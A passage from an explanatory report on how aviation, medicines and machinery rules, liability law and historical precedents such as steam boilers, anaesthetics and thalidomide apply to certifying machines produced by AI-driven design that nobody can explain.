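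An antenna or a passive sheet of metal would usually fall outside DO-254, but it would still have to pass performance tests and environmental tests, such as those for heat, vibration and lightning. Aviation's rules are therefore less demanding for an evolved antenna than for an evolved chip, even if nobody can explain how either works.

The automated design system is a tool, and aviation has rules for tools too. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes that DO-330, the standard for qualifying software tools, sets the level of scrutiny by how much damage a tool could do and how critical its product is. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output, but does need it if they rely on that output unchecked. Other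 industries may get comparable rules, since ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools in the draft standard ISO 22440.

Under EASA's position, an opaque design program needs no explanation if its output is fully verified. But full verification is a demanding standard, because a check covers only the conditions somebody thought to include, and here engineers have no known operating principle to help them identify those conditions.

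### Aviation's pending rules for AI

EASA published its main proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, which EASA drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond to them in September. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September, AVweb still described that proposal as forthcoming.

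The proposal covers AI that assists or cooperates with people. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper that extends to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August.

The corresponding industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which is meant to set out how to develop and assure aeronautical equipment that contains machine learning, is also unfinished. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and example uses planned for the middle of 2027. Manufacturers therefore can't yet claim to comply with it, nor can certifiers require them to. In the United States too, *Safety Assurance for Artificial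 Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the transport department's library, describes uncertainty over how to certify such systems with confidence.

Even once these documents are final, they may have little relevance to most automatically designed machines, because they cover equipment that contains a learned model. An evolved antenna contains no model and makes no decisions, even if its designers relied heavily on machine learning.

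EASA's paper shows what regulators mean by an explanation. It asks for the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level that suits the context. A manufacturer could provide nearly all of this for an unexplained antenna by stating where it works, how strong the signal is and when not to rely on it, but would struggle to state the assumptions.

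In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, argues that the way AI systems operate must be transparent, open to scrutiny and accessible after a failure, and that "black box" systems are therefore unsuitable. This is close to requiring a stated mechanism, and a regulator who adopted it would exclude unexplained learned systems whatever their test results. Aviation has been more flexible in practice, as with ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system whose decision tables came from an optimiser.

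### Medicines: trials, and an admission on the label

US medicines law relies mostly on evidence about the product. To show that a new drug works, the statute requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations". 21 CFR 314.126 lists the criteria for these studies, none of which concerns how the drug works. A study must have a clear objective and a valid comparison, for example with a placebo or an existing treatment. Its methods of choosing patients and assigning them to groups must limit bias, its measurements must be reliable, and its analysis must be adequate to assess the drug's effect.

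Under 21 CFR 201.57, a drug's prescribing information must summarise what is known about its mechanism of action in humans. If the mechanism is unknown, the label must say so, as the labels of some widely used medicines do. Neither aviation nor machinery law has a comparable standard statement, although one would cost manufacturers almost nothing and give operators useful information.

Medicines regulators are strict about what the product is. The application has to specify the drug's composition, its manufacturing process and the tests that each batch must pass. Under 21 CFR 314.70, a company generally needs approval before it changes the formulation, including the inactive ingredients. This is sensible if nobody is sure why a drug works, because an "inactive" ingredient might matter. By the same reasoning, the maker of an unexplained circuit would need approval before changing its solder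 or paint.

The randomised trial itself is harder to apply to machines. It measures an average effect across patients who differ in ways doctors don't know about, and doctors accept some harm in return for a larger benefit. An airliner's flight control system has to avoid even one catastrophe in a billion hours, and an average from a few thousand cases can't come close to demonstrating that. Trial evidence might be enough for machines with modest requirements, such as an antenna whose occasional dropouts are only annoying.

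### Machinery: learning machines and learned designs

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Safety components and systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer must consider hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, keep records of safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct it at any time.

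These rules were written for a robot whose safety system goes on learning. A fixed gripper that a learning system designed is a different matter, since its shape on the day it is scrapped will be its shape on the day it left the factory, apart from wear. The "self-evolving" rules do not cover it. (A neural network that a manufacturer trains and then freezes is harder to place, because it used machine learning but no longer evolves.)

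Most fixed machinery is not on the lists that require an outside assessment, so the manufacturer checks it and declares that it conforms. The gripper could therefore reach the market without any certifier having seen it, even if nobody could explain why it holds things so well. That is defensible for a gripper, because it is obvious when it drops something. It is harder to defend for a structural part with an unfamiliar shape, where the problem may be a crack that takes ten years to grow.

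The manufacturer must still compile a technical file, which is the closest the regulation comes to requiring a stated mechanism. The file must include drawings, with the descriptions and explanations needed to understand how the machinery operates, and this has always been routine for a press or a saw. An unexplained machine would satisfy the clause if "operates" means what the machine does when switched on, but not if it means how the parts produce that result. A market inspector who wanted to challenge an unexplained machine would probably start with this clause, but he would have a better case if he could also point to a hazard that went unassessed because the explanation was missing.

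### A floating wind platform described as certifiable

The rules above were all written with human designers in mind. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) submitted an automated design to a real certifier. Their system, called The AI Engineer, designed a floating steel foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. A large language model ran the process, choosing which engineering program to call next and changing the plan when a program failed or a limit was exceeded. Conventional simulators calculated the physics.

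The system first worked out the general layout. It removed material where stresses were low and restored it where they were high, using a structural simulator called CalculiX, to find a stiff arrangement for a fixed amount of material. Next it scaled the layout up to the required power. It kept the vertical dimensions and multiplied the horizontal ones by an initial factor of

√(P_target / P_base),

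where P is the turbine's rated power. A platform scaled up from 5 to 20 megawatts would thus start out twice as wide.

In the last stage, a search adjusted the diameters and wall thicknesses of the steel tubes to minimise the total weight. In operation, the platform's tilt had to stay within 5 degrees on average and 10 degrees at its maximum. No member could exceed its permitted load, and the structure's natural frequency had to avoid the frequencies at which the turbine would shake it. Calculated fatigue damage over 25 years had to stay below a third of the level at which the steel is expected to fail. A second simulator, Zwind, modelled the wind, waves, moorings and turbine controls together.

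The human baseline was TuQiang, a 20-megawatt demonstration project that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The automated design needed 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt against TuQiang's 278, and cost 18,197 yuan per kilowatt against 19,800. Both figures are 8.1 per cent lower, and the steel saving is about 450 tonnes per platform. The team includes TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation, so the baseline figures are probably sound. But the results come from single simulator runs. The automated design is also still a concept, and detailed design often adds steel, so part of the saving may disappear.

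The China Classification Society, which approves ships and offshore structures, gave the platform an Approval in Principle. This confirms that a concept complies with the relevant rules and is worth developing. Yu and colleagues state that it does not replace detailed design approval, fabrication inspection or type approval, so "certifiable" did not mean that anyone had certified the platform. The type T in the certificate's claim does not exist yet, because nobody has drawn the welds. The operating domain D is also incomplete, because the effects of breaking and slamming waves still need tests in a wave tank or much heavier computation.

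The review was still serious. The society's experts sent three rounds of questions, first on the overall design and its stability, then on strength and fatigue, and then on the moorings and behaviour in extreme conditions. The team replied with further analyses and revised the design. It could answer faster because its logs let it trace each disputed figure to the calculation that produced it. This evidence about the design process was useful, but it helped the experts check the numbers rather than find out how the platform works.

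Yu and colleagues claim more for another part of the system, an Automated Reviewer that gives each candidate a score out of 100. They say the approval confirms that a score of 85 or more predicts what a professional regulator will decide. The evidence is thin, because they submitted only one candidate, which scored 91 and passed after revisions. To show that the threshold predicts anything, they would also have needed to submit designs that scored below it and see them fail. A classification society also doesn't refuse a platform for being expensive, yet steel use and cost make up 55 per cent of the score.

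They also ran a separate scoring of 11 existing projects against classification rules and compared the results with the Automated Reviewer's. The rank correlation was 0.717, and they report close agreement on 89 per cent of projects. (No whole number out of 11 gives 89 per cent, so they may have counted the 55 individual scores.) This suggests that the two scoring methods have a good deal in common, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a human panel would agree with either.

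The platform consists of steel columns and braces derived from a known type of platform, and any naval architect could say what each one is for, so it isn't an unexplained machine. The study shows that a certifier will consider an understandable design on its merits even when the process that produced it is opaque. The society has not had to decide what it would do with a structure whose members had no recognisable purpose.

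### Matching each AI contribution to a form of assurance

Tan's framework, published in October 2026, divides an engineering project into small units of work. For each unit, it records whether AI takes part, what must happen before anyone uses the output, and what to do if the evidence falls short. The possible arrangements provide different guarantees, and Tan declines to rank them on a single scale.

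| Arrangement | Who or what produces the result | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | AI, with a program that tests each result against written criteria | Every accepted result meets the written criteria, provided the checking program is sound |
| Statistical gate | AI, with an acceptance threshold set on samples that experts have labelled | The error rate among accepted results stays below a limit, at a stated confidence |
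| Human decision | AI drafts or advises, and a named, authorised person decides | Somebody with authority accepted responsibility for the result |
| Established tool | An existing, validated program | The result comes from that program, used within its validated range |
| No AI | Usually people | No AI output went into the result |

The deterministic check is the most promising arrangement for an unexplained machine, because it makes no difference how the design came about. With i for the input, o for the design and S for the written criteria, the guarantee is

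accepted(i, o) ⇒ S(i, o).

If the checking program is sound, any design that passes satisfies the specification, S, whether or not anyone understands how the design works. Tan mainly warns that S is only somebody's translation of the real requirement. If S specifies only the thermostat's reading, a controller that heats the thermostat and leaves the room cold would pass a sound check. A person's recorded approval of S does not prove that S captures what people need, and a hidden dependency can go undetected where S differs from those needs.

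The statistical gate helps less. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below a limit α, experts must check roughly 3/α accepted results and find no errors. Tan calculates that this takes 299 results for a limit of 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. The guarantee applies only to the same kind of task and the same version of the AI, and has to be recalibrated after a material change to either. The task must also recur, so a company that generates thousands of similar brackets might use the gate, but the designers of a single wind platform have no population to sample from.

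Tan tried the framework on a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing spar, divided into 17 units. An AI wrote the program that generated the part's geometry, and the result passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. Stress analysis divides a part into a mesh of small pieces, which engineers refine until the answer stops changing. The calculated stresses were comfortably low, but the evidence that they had stopped changing did not meet the standard set beforehand, so the workflow did not count them as a pass and sent them to an engineer.

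Tan designed and ran this single demonstration, and he does not claim that the spar is certified or structurally safe. It still illustrates a valuable rule, which is that a certifier should decide what evidence he needs before he sees how well a machine performs. The rule is useful for unexplained machines because they tend to have excellent performance figures.

### Who signs, and who is liable

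In all three industries, the manufacturer must vouch for its product first. An aircraft maker has to show compliance and state that it has done so before the FAA issues a type certificate. A drug company submits and signs its application. A machinery manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity on its own responsibility, even where a notified body has examined the design. Yu and colleagues argue that in automated design, too, the engineer who submits a design should remain ultimately accountable for it. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, likewise say that mechanical engineers cannot give up traceability and accountability.

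Tan points out that a person with the authority to approve something can still be wrong, and cites research in which experts as well as novices came to trust automation too readily. An engineer who signs for an ordinary machine usually has his own opinion about whether it will work, but for an unexplained machine he has only the test results and the checks. It would be more honest for him to sign for those, and to say in writing that he doesn't know the operating principle.

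If the machine injures somebody in the EU, who pays will often depend on the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and software counts as a product. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

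That would be a hopeless task for someone hurt by a machine that even its makers can't explain, and the directive allows for this. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if he doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

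Suppose the drone with the unexplained antenna loses its signal in light rain and falls on a passer-by. Nobody can say what went wrong inside the antenna, but she can show that the drone fell shortly after the rain started, that the pilot was using it normally, and that the signal dropped out first. A court might well find a defect likely on that evidence. The manufacturer would then have to prove that the antenna was sound or that something else brought the drone down, and the best way to do so would have been to explain how the antenna works. The presumption shifts much of the burden of the missing explanation from the victim to the company that chose to sell the machine without one.

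The directive gives manufacturers a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict it. But discovering a defect is much easier than explaining how a machine works. If an hour under a garden sprinkler would have revealed the antenna's fault, the defence should fail, even if nobody can explain the antenna.

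An approval doesn't settle who is liable for harm. Courts take compliance with safety rules into account, but a compliant product can still be defective. The certifier's own liability varies by country. In a 2017 case about faulty breast implants, the EU's Court of Justice left a notified body's liability to patients largely to national law. The EU's product liability directive protects individuals, so a wind farm company whose platform sinks would have to rely on its contracts and insurance.

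### Why a rerun makes a new machine

Suppose a manufacturer reruns the design software for an approved machine, perhaps to save a little weight, using the same program and specification. The rerun can produce a different layout, as when Zhou and colleagues' program found two layouts for one target. Physical details alone define the type of an unexplained machine, so a different layout is a new type and needs its own approval, even if the manufacturer considers it the same product.

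In principle, a manufacturer who reuses the same software, settings and starting random number may get an identical file, which is the same design and needs no new approval. Exact repetition is harder when a language model directs the work. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that random variation in the model affects its planning decisions. For regulatory submissions, they recommend several runs from different starting points, with the versions of all the tools frozen. A certifier could learn something about the process from the variation between those runs, but would be approving only one of the resulting designs.

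Existing rules on changes lead to the same conclusion. Under the FAA's section 21.619, if a change to approved equipment is so extensive that it requires a substantially complete investigation of compliance, the manufacturer must give the equipment a new model designation and apply for a new authorisation. When engineers understand a machine, they can often argue that a change affects only one function and repeat only the tests for that function. If they don't know how it works, they can't make that argument, so even a modest change may require the full investigation. This applies to changing a few pixels by hand as much as to a rerun, since one added pixel can substantially alter a circuit's response.

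Corrections run into the same problem. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg, 2026) considers a deliberately extreme future in which programs generate all software and engineers hardly understand the code. Engineers who found a defect would correct the generating process and produce the software again. Frattini and colleagues think that certifying such code would take new techniques, and they expect safety-critical systems to be generated this way later, if at all. Under present rules, correcting one fault in this way could replace a machine that has a known fault and a long test record with one that has no known fault but no long test record either.

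Each approval has to cover one frozen design file, rather than the design software and everything it produces, until somebody finds a check complete enough to replace knowledge of how the designs can vary safely. A partial precedent for broader approval is that US regulators clear some implants that manufacturers shape to fit each patient, within set limits on their dimensions. That works because surgeons and engineers know how those dimensions affect the implant and can test the worst cases. A program that flips pixels has no such dimensions, and nobody knows which of its possible layouts is the worst case. The manufacturer should record a digital fingerprint of the approved file so that the certifier can tell whether it has changed.

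## Learning from technologies used before they were understood

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, well over a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Bayer was selling aspirin by 1899, but nobody showed how it worked until 1971. *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks* (Scherer, 2017) uses similar cases, such as smallpox vaccination and antidepressants, to argue against banning opaque AI systems. Scherer says people can live with drugs that nobody fully understands because testing would very likely have exposed any hidden danger. The maker of an unexplained machine could make almost the same argument.

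The argument rests on history, which supports only part of it. How well people fared with a technology they couldn't explain depended a good deal on how soon they noticed the harm and how widely a bad design had spread by then.

### Steam boilers

Early engine builders knew the operating principle of their machines and what the boiler, cylinder and piston were for. But they lacked a theory of heat and, more dangerously, an explanation of why boilers burst. By Polanyi's standard, a steam engine was never an unexplained machine, so it should have been easier to certify than an evolved circuit.

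Most boilers that exploded on the Mississippi and its tributaries did so at or near a dock. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why. Crews kept the fires burning during stops to save the time needed to raise steam again. But the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. River engineers knew that low boiler water and explosions went together, but they didn't know the reason.

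Other people had reasons that were wrong. One popular theory held that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. According to another, water entering an overheated boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. In 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people, the House of Representatives discussed barring high-pressure engines from steamboats. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that members had virtually no information about engines or boilers, and the resolution died. A ban might have missed the main danger, since Langlois and colleagues cite an 1830s congressional report in which low-pressure boilers had injured more people than high-pressure ones. (That is a count of injuries, and it doesn't allow for how many boilers of each kind were in use.)

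A boiler explosion near Memphis in 1830 killed about 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836, Alexander Dallas Bache and his team ran experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. They showed that water did not decompose in the boiler, and that injecting water into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure instead of raising it. They also showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure, so a safety valve could not prevent every explosion.

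Few people on the rivers read any of this. The Institute published the report in its own journal and printed 500 separate copies. The Commissioner of Patents reissued long extracts only in 1849, in a printing of 10,000 copies. False theories lasted much longer. *Boiler Explosions*, an online archive of the heating trade, includes an 1872 magazine article refuting a theory of "explosive electricity".

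Congress passed its first steamboat safety act in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Inspectors had to examine boilers twice a year, but the act gave them no criteria, and just looking at a boiler was almost useless for judging its strength. The boat's owner paid them five dollars per inspection, which was their only pay under the act. The act also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money. Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the act on explosions or deaths.

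The second act, in 1852, was much more demanding. Once a year, inspectors, now paid by the government, had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch (psi). Boats needed an adequate supply of feed water and a safety valve in a locked case, so that the crew could not tamper with it. Boilermakers had to use iron plate stamped according to its quality, and engineers had to hold a licence.

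Multiplying Langlois and colleagues' yearly rates by the distance people travelled gives 103 explosions on the western rivers in the eight years to 1852 and 47 in the eight years after. Deaths fell from 1,191 to 578, even though travel rose by about 70 per cent. The act accounts for some of the decline, but explosions per mile had already fallen about tenfold between 1825 and 1852. After allowing for that trend, the age of the fleet and crowding, Langlois and colleagues estimate that the explosion rate was about 65 per cent lower once the act was in force. Their model has no term for better pumps, which were spreading in the same years, so this estimate probably overstates the act's effect.

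They also suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their own figures give this little support. When they tested for a change beginning in 1850, just after the 10,000 copies came out, they found no statistically significant change.

Most of the safeguards that worked came from workshops. The best was probably the "doctor" pump, which kept feeding the boilers while the boat was at the dock. Ironworkers learned to shape boiler heads from wrought iron instead of cast iron. Around 1850, glassmakers produced a tube that steam did not cloud, which let the crew see the water level. The Franklin Institute's team had criticised the older gauges and poor iron, but river engineers could fit a doctor pump without reading its report.

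*The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) traces the history of the Evans safety guard, the boiler safeguard that owed most to laboratory work. The guard used a metal alloy that was supposed to melt at a set temperature and so warn of an overheated boiler. One captain said he would happily stand over boilers fitted with it and defy anyone to blow them up. By 1855 the Treasury had put the guard on hundreds of boats, but it apparently didn't work well. Engineers called it "humbug", and it was gone by the early 1860s.

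The yearly pressure test required no theory of steam, only the knowledge that a shell which holds at 165 psi will also hold at 110. This is obvious for a boiler, but it would be a guess for an evolved circuit, which may work at one and a half times its normal voltage and still misbehave at the normal one. The test used cold water, so it could not show what happened when fire heated a dry plate. The separate rule about feed water had to cover that danger.

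In 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) completed its first boiler code, nine years after a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. By then engineers could calculate the pressure a shell would bear, and the code limited the working pressure to

P = S·t·E / (R·F),

where S is the strength of the plate, t its thickness, E the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the plate's, and R the inside radius. F is a factor of safety, which the code set at 5 for new boilers. A typical river boiler was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron. If the iron could bear 50,000 psi and the joints were as strong as the plate, the formula would allow 119 psi. Real riveted joints were a good deal weaker, so the 1852 limit of 110 psi was bolder than it looks.

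The formula combines theory with an allowance for ignorance. Engineers did not know exactly how strong a particular plate was, so they required five times the strength they thought they needed. They could do this because they knew what the plate was for and that thicker plate was safer. Nobody knows a similar rule for the metal in a pixelated combiner, where adding more may help the circuit or ruin it.

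### Medicines

Doctors began using many drugs with less understanding than the boilermakers had. They knew that a substance relieved pain or fever, but not how it did so.

People used willow bark to treat rheumatism for thousands of years before Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made aspirin from a related compound in 1897. *The mechanism of action of aspirin* (2003) describes British pharmacologist John Vane's 1971 discovery that aspirin blocks an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins, which cause inflammation, pain and fever. Some prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining from acid, so the same discovery explained why aspirin damages stomachs.

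Until then, doctors had controlled aspirin by dose and experience, with some bad results. The University of Bristol's *Aspirin* (1996) mentions a suggestion that high doses contributed to deaths in the influenza pandemic of 1918–19. Aspirin can also be fatal to children with a viral illness, through a rare condition called Reye's syndrome. Researchers established that link only around 1980, although aspirin had been on sale for some eighty years and Vane had discovered its mechanism nearly a decade earlier.

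Knowing the mechanism did help people design new drugs. About twenty years after Vane's discovery, researchers found that the enzyme comes in two forms, one that mainly does useful work and one that causes many of the symptoms of inflammation. Companies developed painkillers that mainly blocked the second form and spared the stomach. Merck withdrew one of these, Vioxx, in 2004 after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

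General anaesthetics are the strongest example of a technology that people have relied on successfully without being able to explain how it works. William Morton demonstrated ether in 1846, and *Windows to Consciousness* cites an estimate that more than 300 million patients a year now receive a general anaesthetic. Yet *Perioperative Cerebral Metabolism in Patients Under General Anaesthesia With Sevoflurane or Propofol* states that it is still not well understood how these drugs cause a reversible loss of consciousness.

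Researchers have learned some things about anaesthetics without knowing how they work. *Touch, light, wounding* recounts how Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton found, around 1900, that an anaesthetic's strength rises with its solubility in fat. They concluded that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb found the same relationship in a firefly protein that contained no fat, so the pattern could not show that anaesthetics act on membranes. Researchers have since found several proteins in the nervous system that anaesthetics affect, but *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* describes continuing doubt over which matter most.

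Hannah Greener, fifteen, died under chloroform in 1848 during an operation on a toenail, only months after doctors began using the drug. For decades doctors disagreed over whether chloroform killed by stopping the breathing or the heart. In 1889 a commission in Hyderabad decided that breathing always failed first, and advised anaesthetists to watch the breathing and not the pulse. In 1911 Goodman Levy showed in experiments on cats that light chloroform anaesthesia could stop the heart suddenly, which meant that the commission had relied on a false explanation and advised anaesthetists to ignore a warning sign.

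The method of control does not depend on either theory. A trained person stays with the patient throughout, watches several signs, adjusts the dose and can stop giving the drug. The patient usually recovers when the drug wears off. Few machines are supervised this closely, and a flight computer can fail at a moment that leaves nobody time to intervene.

People sometimes overstate how many drugs are unexplained. According to earlier reviews, 7 per cent of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body on which a drug mainly acts), and up to 18 per cent lacked a well-defined mechanism. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) checked these figures in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*. They took 1,382 approved drugs from a public database and set aside those for which the question made little sense, such as drugs applied to the skin. This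 left 78 without a known target. A program then compared each drug's chemical structure with those of substances known to act on more than 2,500 targets, and suggested likely targets.

For most of the 78, somebody had already published a sensible target, but the database lacked it. After further searching and an update to the database, only 13 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or about 1 per cent, still had no known target. In a worldwide list of 1,431 drugs, the number without a known target fell from 352 to 44 according to the paper's abstract, or 41 according to its text. Most of these drugs were merely unexamined, in the sense used earlier for machines.

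The accepted explanation for one nausea drug, benzquinamide, was wrong. Reference works attributed its effects to two families of receptors, but Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues found no direct evidence for this in the literature, and when they tested the drug, it had no substantial effect on either family. A certifier given an account of how a machine works should therefore ask what experiment would have shown the account to be false, and whether anyone did that experiment.

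The figure of 13 counts only drugs without a known target. A target is just the first step of a mechanism, so the figure leaves out drugs such as general anaesthetics, which have known targets but still lack an explanation. The count dates from 2012, and approvals since then will have changed it. Trial and error is still part of the search for drugs. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues cite a finding that 37 per cent of first-of-their-kind drugs came from screening for a useful effect, without a target in mind.

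### Thalidomide

Thalidomide, the worst failure among these medicines, did its harm outside the population in which anyone had tested it. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957. It seemed very safe because even large overdoses rarely killed, and doctors in dozens of countries also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Nobody had properly tested whether it could harm an unborn child. By the time the company withdrew it in late 1961, it had harmed more than 10,000 children, many of whom had severely shortened limbs.

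In the terms of a certificate, the claim about adults was roughly right and the operating domain was wrong. It is tempting to conclude that an explanation would have prevented the disaster, but an explanation of how thalidomide makes adults sleepy need not have said anything about limbs. A test in pregnant animals of a suitable species could have revealed the danger without explaining it. (Rats and mice are much less sensitive to the drug than rabbits or people, so the choice of species mattered.)

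The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for more evidence of safety. She was worried at first about nerve damage in adults, not birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring adequate and well-controlled studies of a drug's effectiveness. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, under a programme of pregnancy tests, contraception and registered prescribers. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it harms the foetus until 2010, twelve years after regulators had learned how to restrict the drug.

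Scherer is right that people can manage a drug without understanding it, but he is less convincing when he says that testing would very likely expose hidden dangers. Vioxx went through the modern approval process and was later withdrawn over safety concerns. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only about a one in four chance of including a single case. Medicine copes because doctors keep reporting harm after approval and regulators can withdraw a drug or narrow its use.

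### The wheel experiment

These histories leave open how a technology improves when its users can't explain it. Maxime Derex and colleagues studied the question in a laboratory in Lille and published the result in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019. They used a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could slide along it. Two things determined the wheel's speed. Weights close to the hub made it easier to spin, and an off-centre balance could give it a quicker start.

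French students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and every student after the first could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel would be faster, or that there would be no difference.

Across 14 chains, the wheels' average time on the last attempt fell from about 29 seconds for the first student to about 25 for the fifth, roughly 70 per cent of the possible gain in speed. The students' measured understanding did not improve. The average test score was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth, where guessing would give 3.33.

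In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels ended up no faster than those from the other chains. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about one factor came to understand that factor better and the other worse, probably because they tried only the kinds of wheel that the theory recommended. If a manufacturer explains only half of how a machine works, a certifier may likewise focus on testing the half that is already safe.

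François Osiurak and colleagues doubted that the students had learned nothing. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* points out that "no difference" was never the right answer on the students' test. A student who expected the three answers to come up equally often would choose it about a third of the time and lose marks no matter how well he understood the wheel. Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel in Lyon, wrote two tests of 24 questions without that option, and found that understanding rose along the chains together with speed. They concluded that technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects behave, is important to how technology accumulates.

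A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* reports that speed rose again, while scores on the ten-question test rose only slightly and were unrelated to speed. But the participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues think the original test was flawed because people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

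Their evidence for growing understanding is weaker than it looks. Everyone but the first participant in each chain read a predecessor's theory before writing their own, so some of the improvement may be copying. A correlation between theories and speeds also doesn't show which came first. Still, the Lyon result and the criticism of the test cast doubt on the original finding that understanding did not improve. Three laboratories have now found the gain in speed.

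The students also had some relevant knowledge from the start. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, a critic named Morin points out that the students avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. Derex and colleagues don't deny that reasoning plays some part.

For automated design, the more important half of this dispute is what people learn along the way. Evolutionary search programs already improve machines through selection without understanding them. People who build and adjust things by hand may pick up some understanding as they go, as the students in Lyon apparently did. When a program makes all the attempts, engineers don't get that practice, and the manufacturer may end up with an excellent machine that none of them has ever adjusted by hand.

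The experiment also measured performance on one unchanging track. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that a copied technique can keep working as long as circumstances stay the same. Its example is manioc, a root that can be poisonous, which people prepare by following inherited steps without knowing the reasons for them. If the usual materials run out or the environment changes, someone who knows the reason for a step has a much better chance of adapting it. Likewise, an unexplained machine may work well until a supplier discontinues one of its materials, such as the paint.

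### What made trial and error tolerable

Steamboats improved in small steps. A standard engine had emerged by the end of the 1830s, and later improvements were mostly in details, such as machining a shaft to hundredths of an inch instead of sixteenths. If a boat with one new part gave trouble, its owner knew to check that part first.

An evolutionary search also takes small steps, but inside a simulator. Zhou and colleagues' program could score up to 960,000 layouts, and the designers built two. People who have to rely on the amplifier therefore go from a conventional combiner to a sheet of pixels in one step. The layouts in between were never exposed to rain, vibration or careless installation, so the search could not eliminate those that would have failed under such conditions.

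A regulator can require small steps in how a design is used. The same unchanged design might begin on a test range, then fly over empty land in mild weather, and only later fly over towns in winter. Limiting how much the design may change between versions would work for boilers, where a slightly thicker plate behaves much like the old one, but it is not enough for a pixelated circuit, where changing a single pixel can make a large difference.

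The failures of older technologies were also mostly local, though they endangered people nearby. When the steamboat *Knoxville* blew up at New Orleans in 1850, according to Bernhardt, one of her boilers landed in the ladies' cabin of another boat. But the rest of the river fleet kept running, and other owners had a chance to learn from the wreck.

A new automated design can lose this protection through mass production. Every copy of an antenna contains the same hidden dependency, so one cold night could make them all fail. Thalidomide is a closer precedent than the *Knoxville*, because the same drug had reached dozens of countries before anyone recognised the harm. A regulator can cap the number of units in service until they have accumulated enough experience, which is the basis of staged release. He might also ask an operator to use two different designs. A network that used one of Zhou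 and colleagues' layouts in half its amplifiers and their other layout in the rest would be less likely to lose them all at once, unless both layouts relied on something the simulator had left out.

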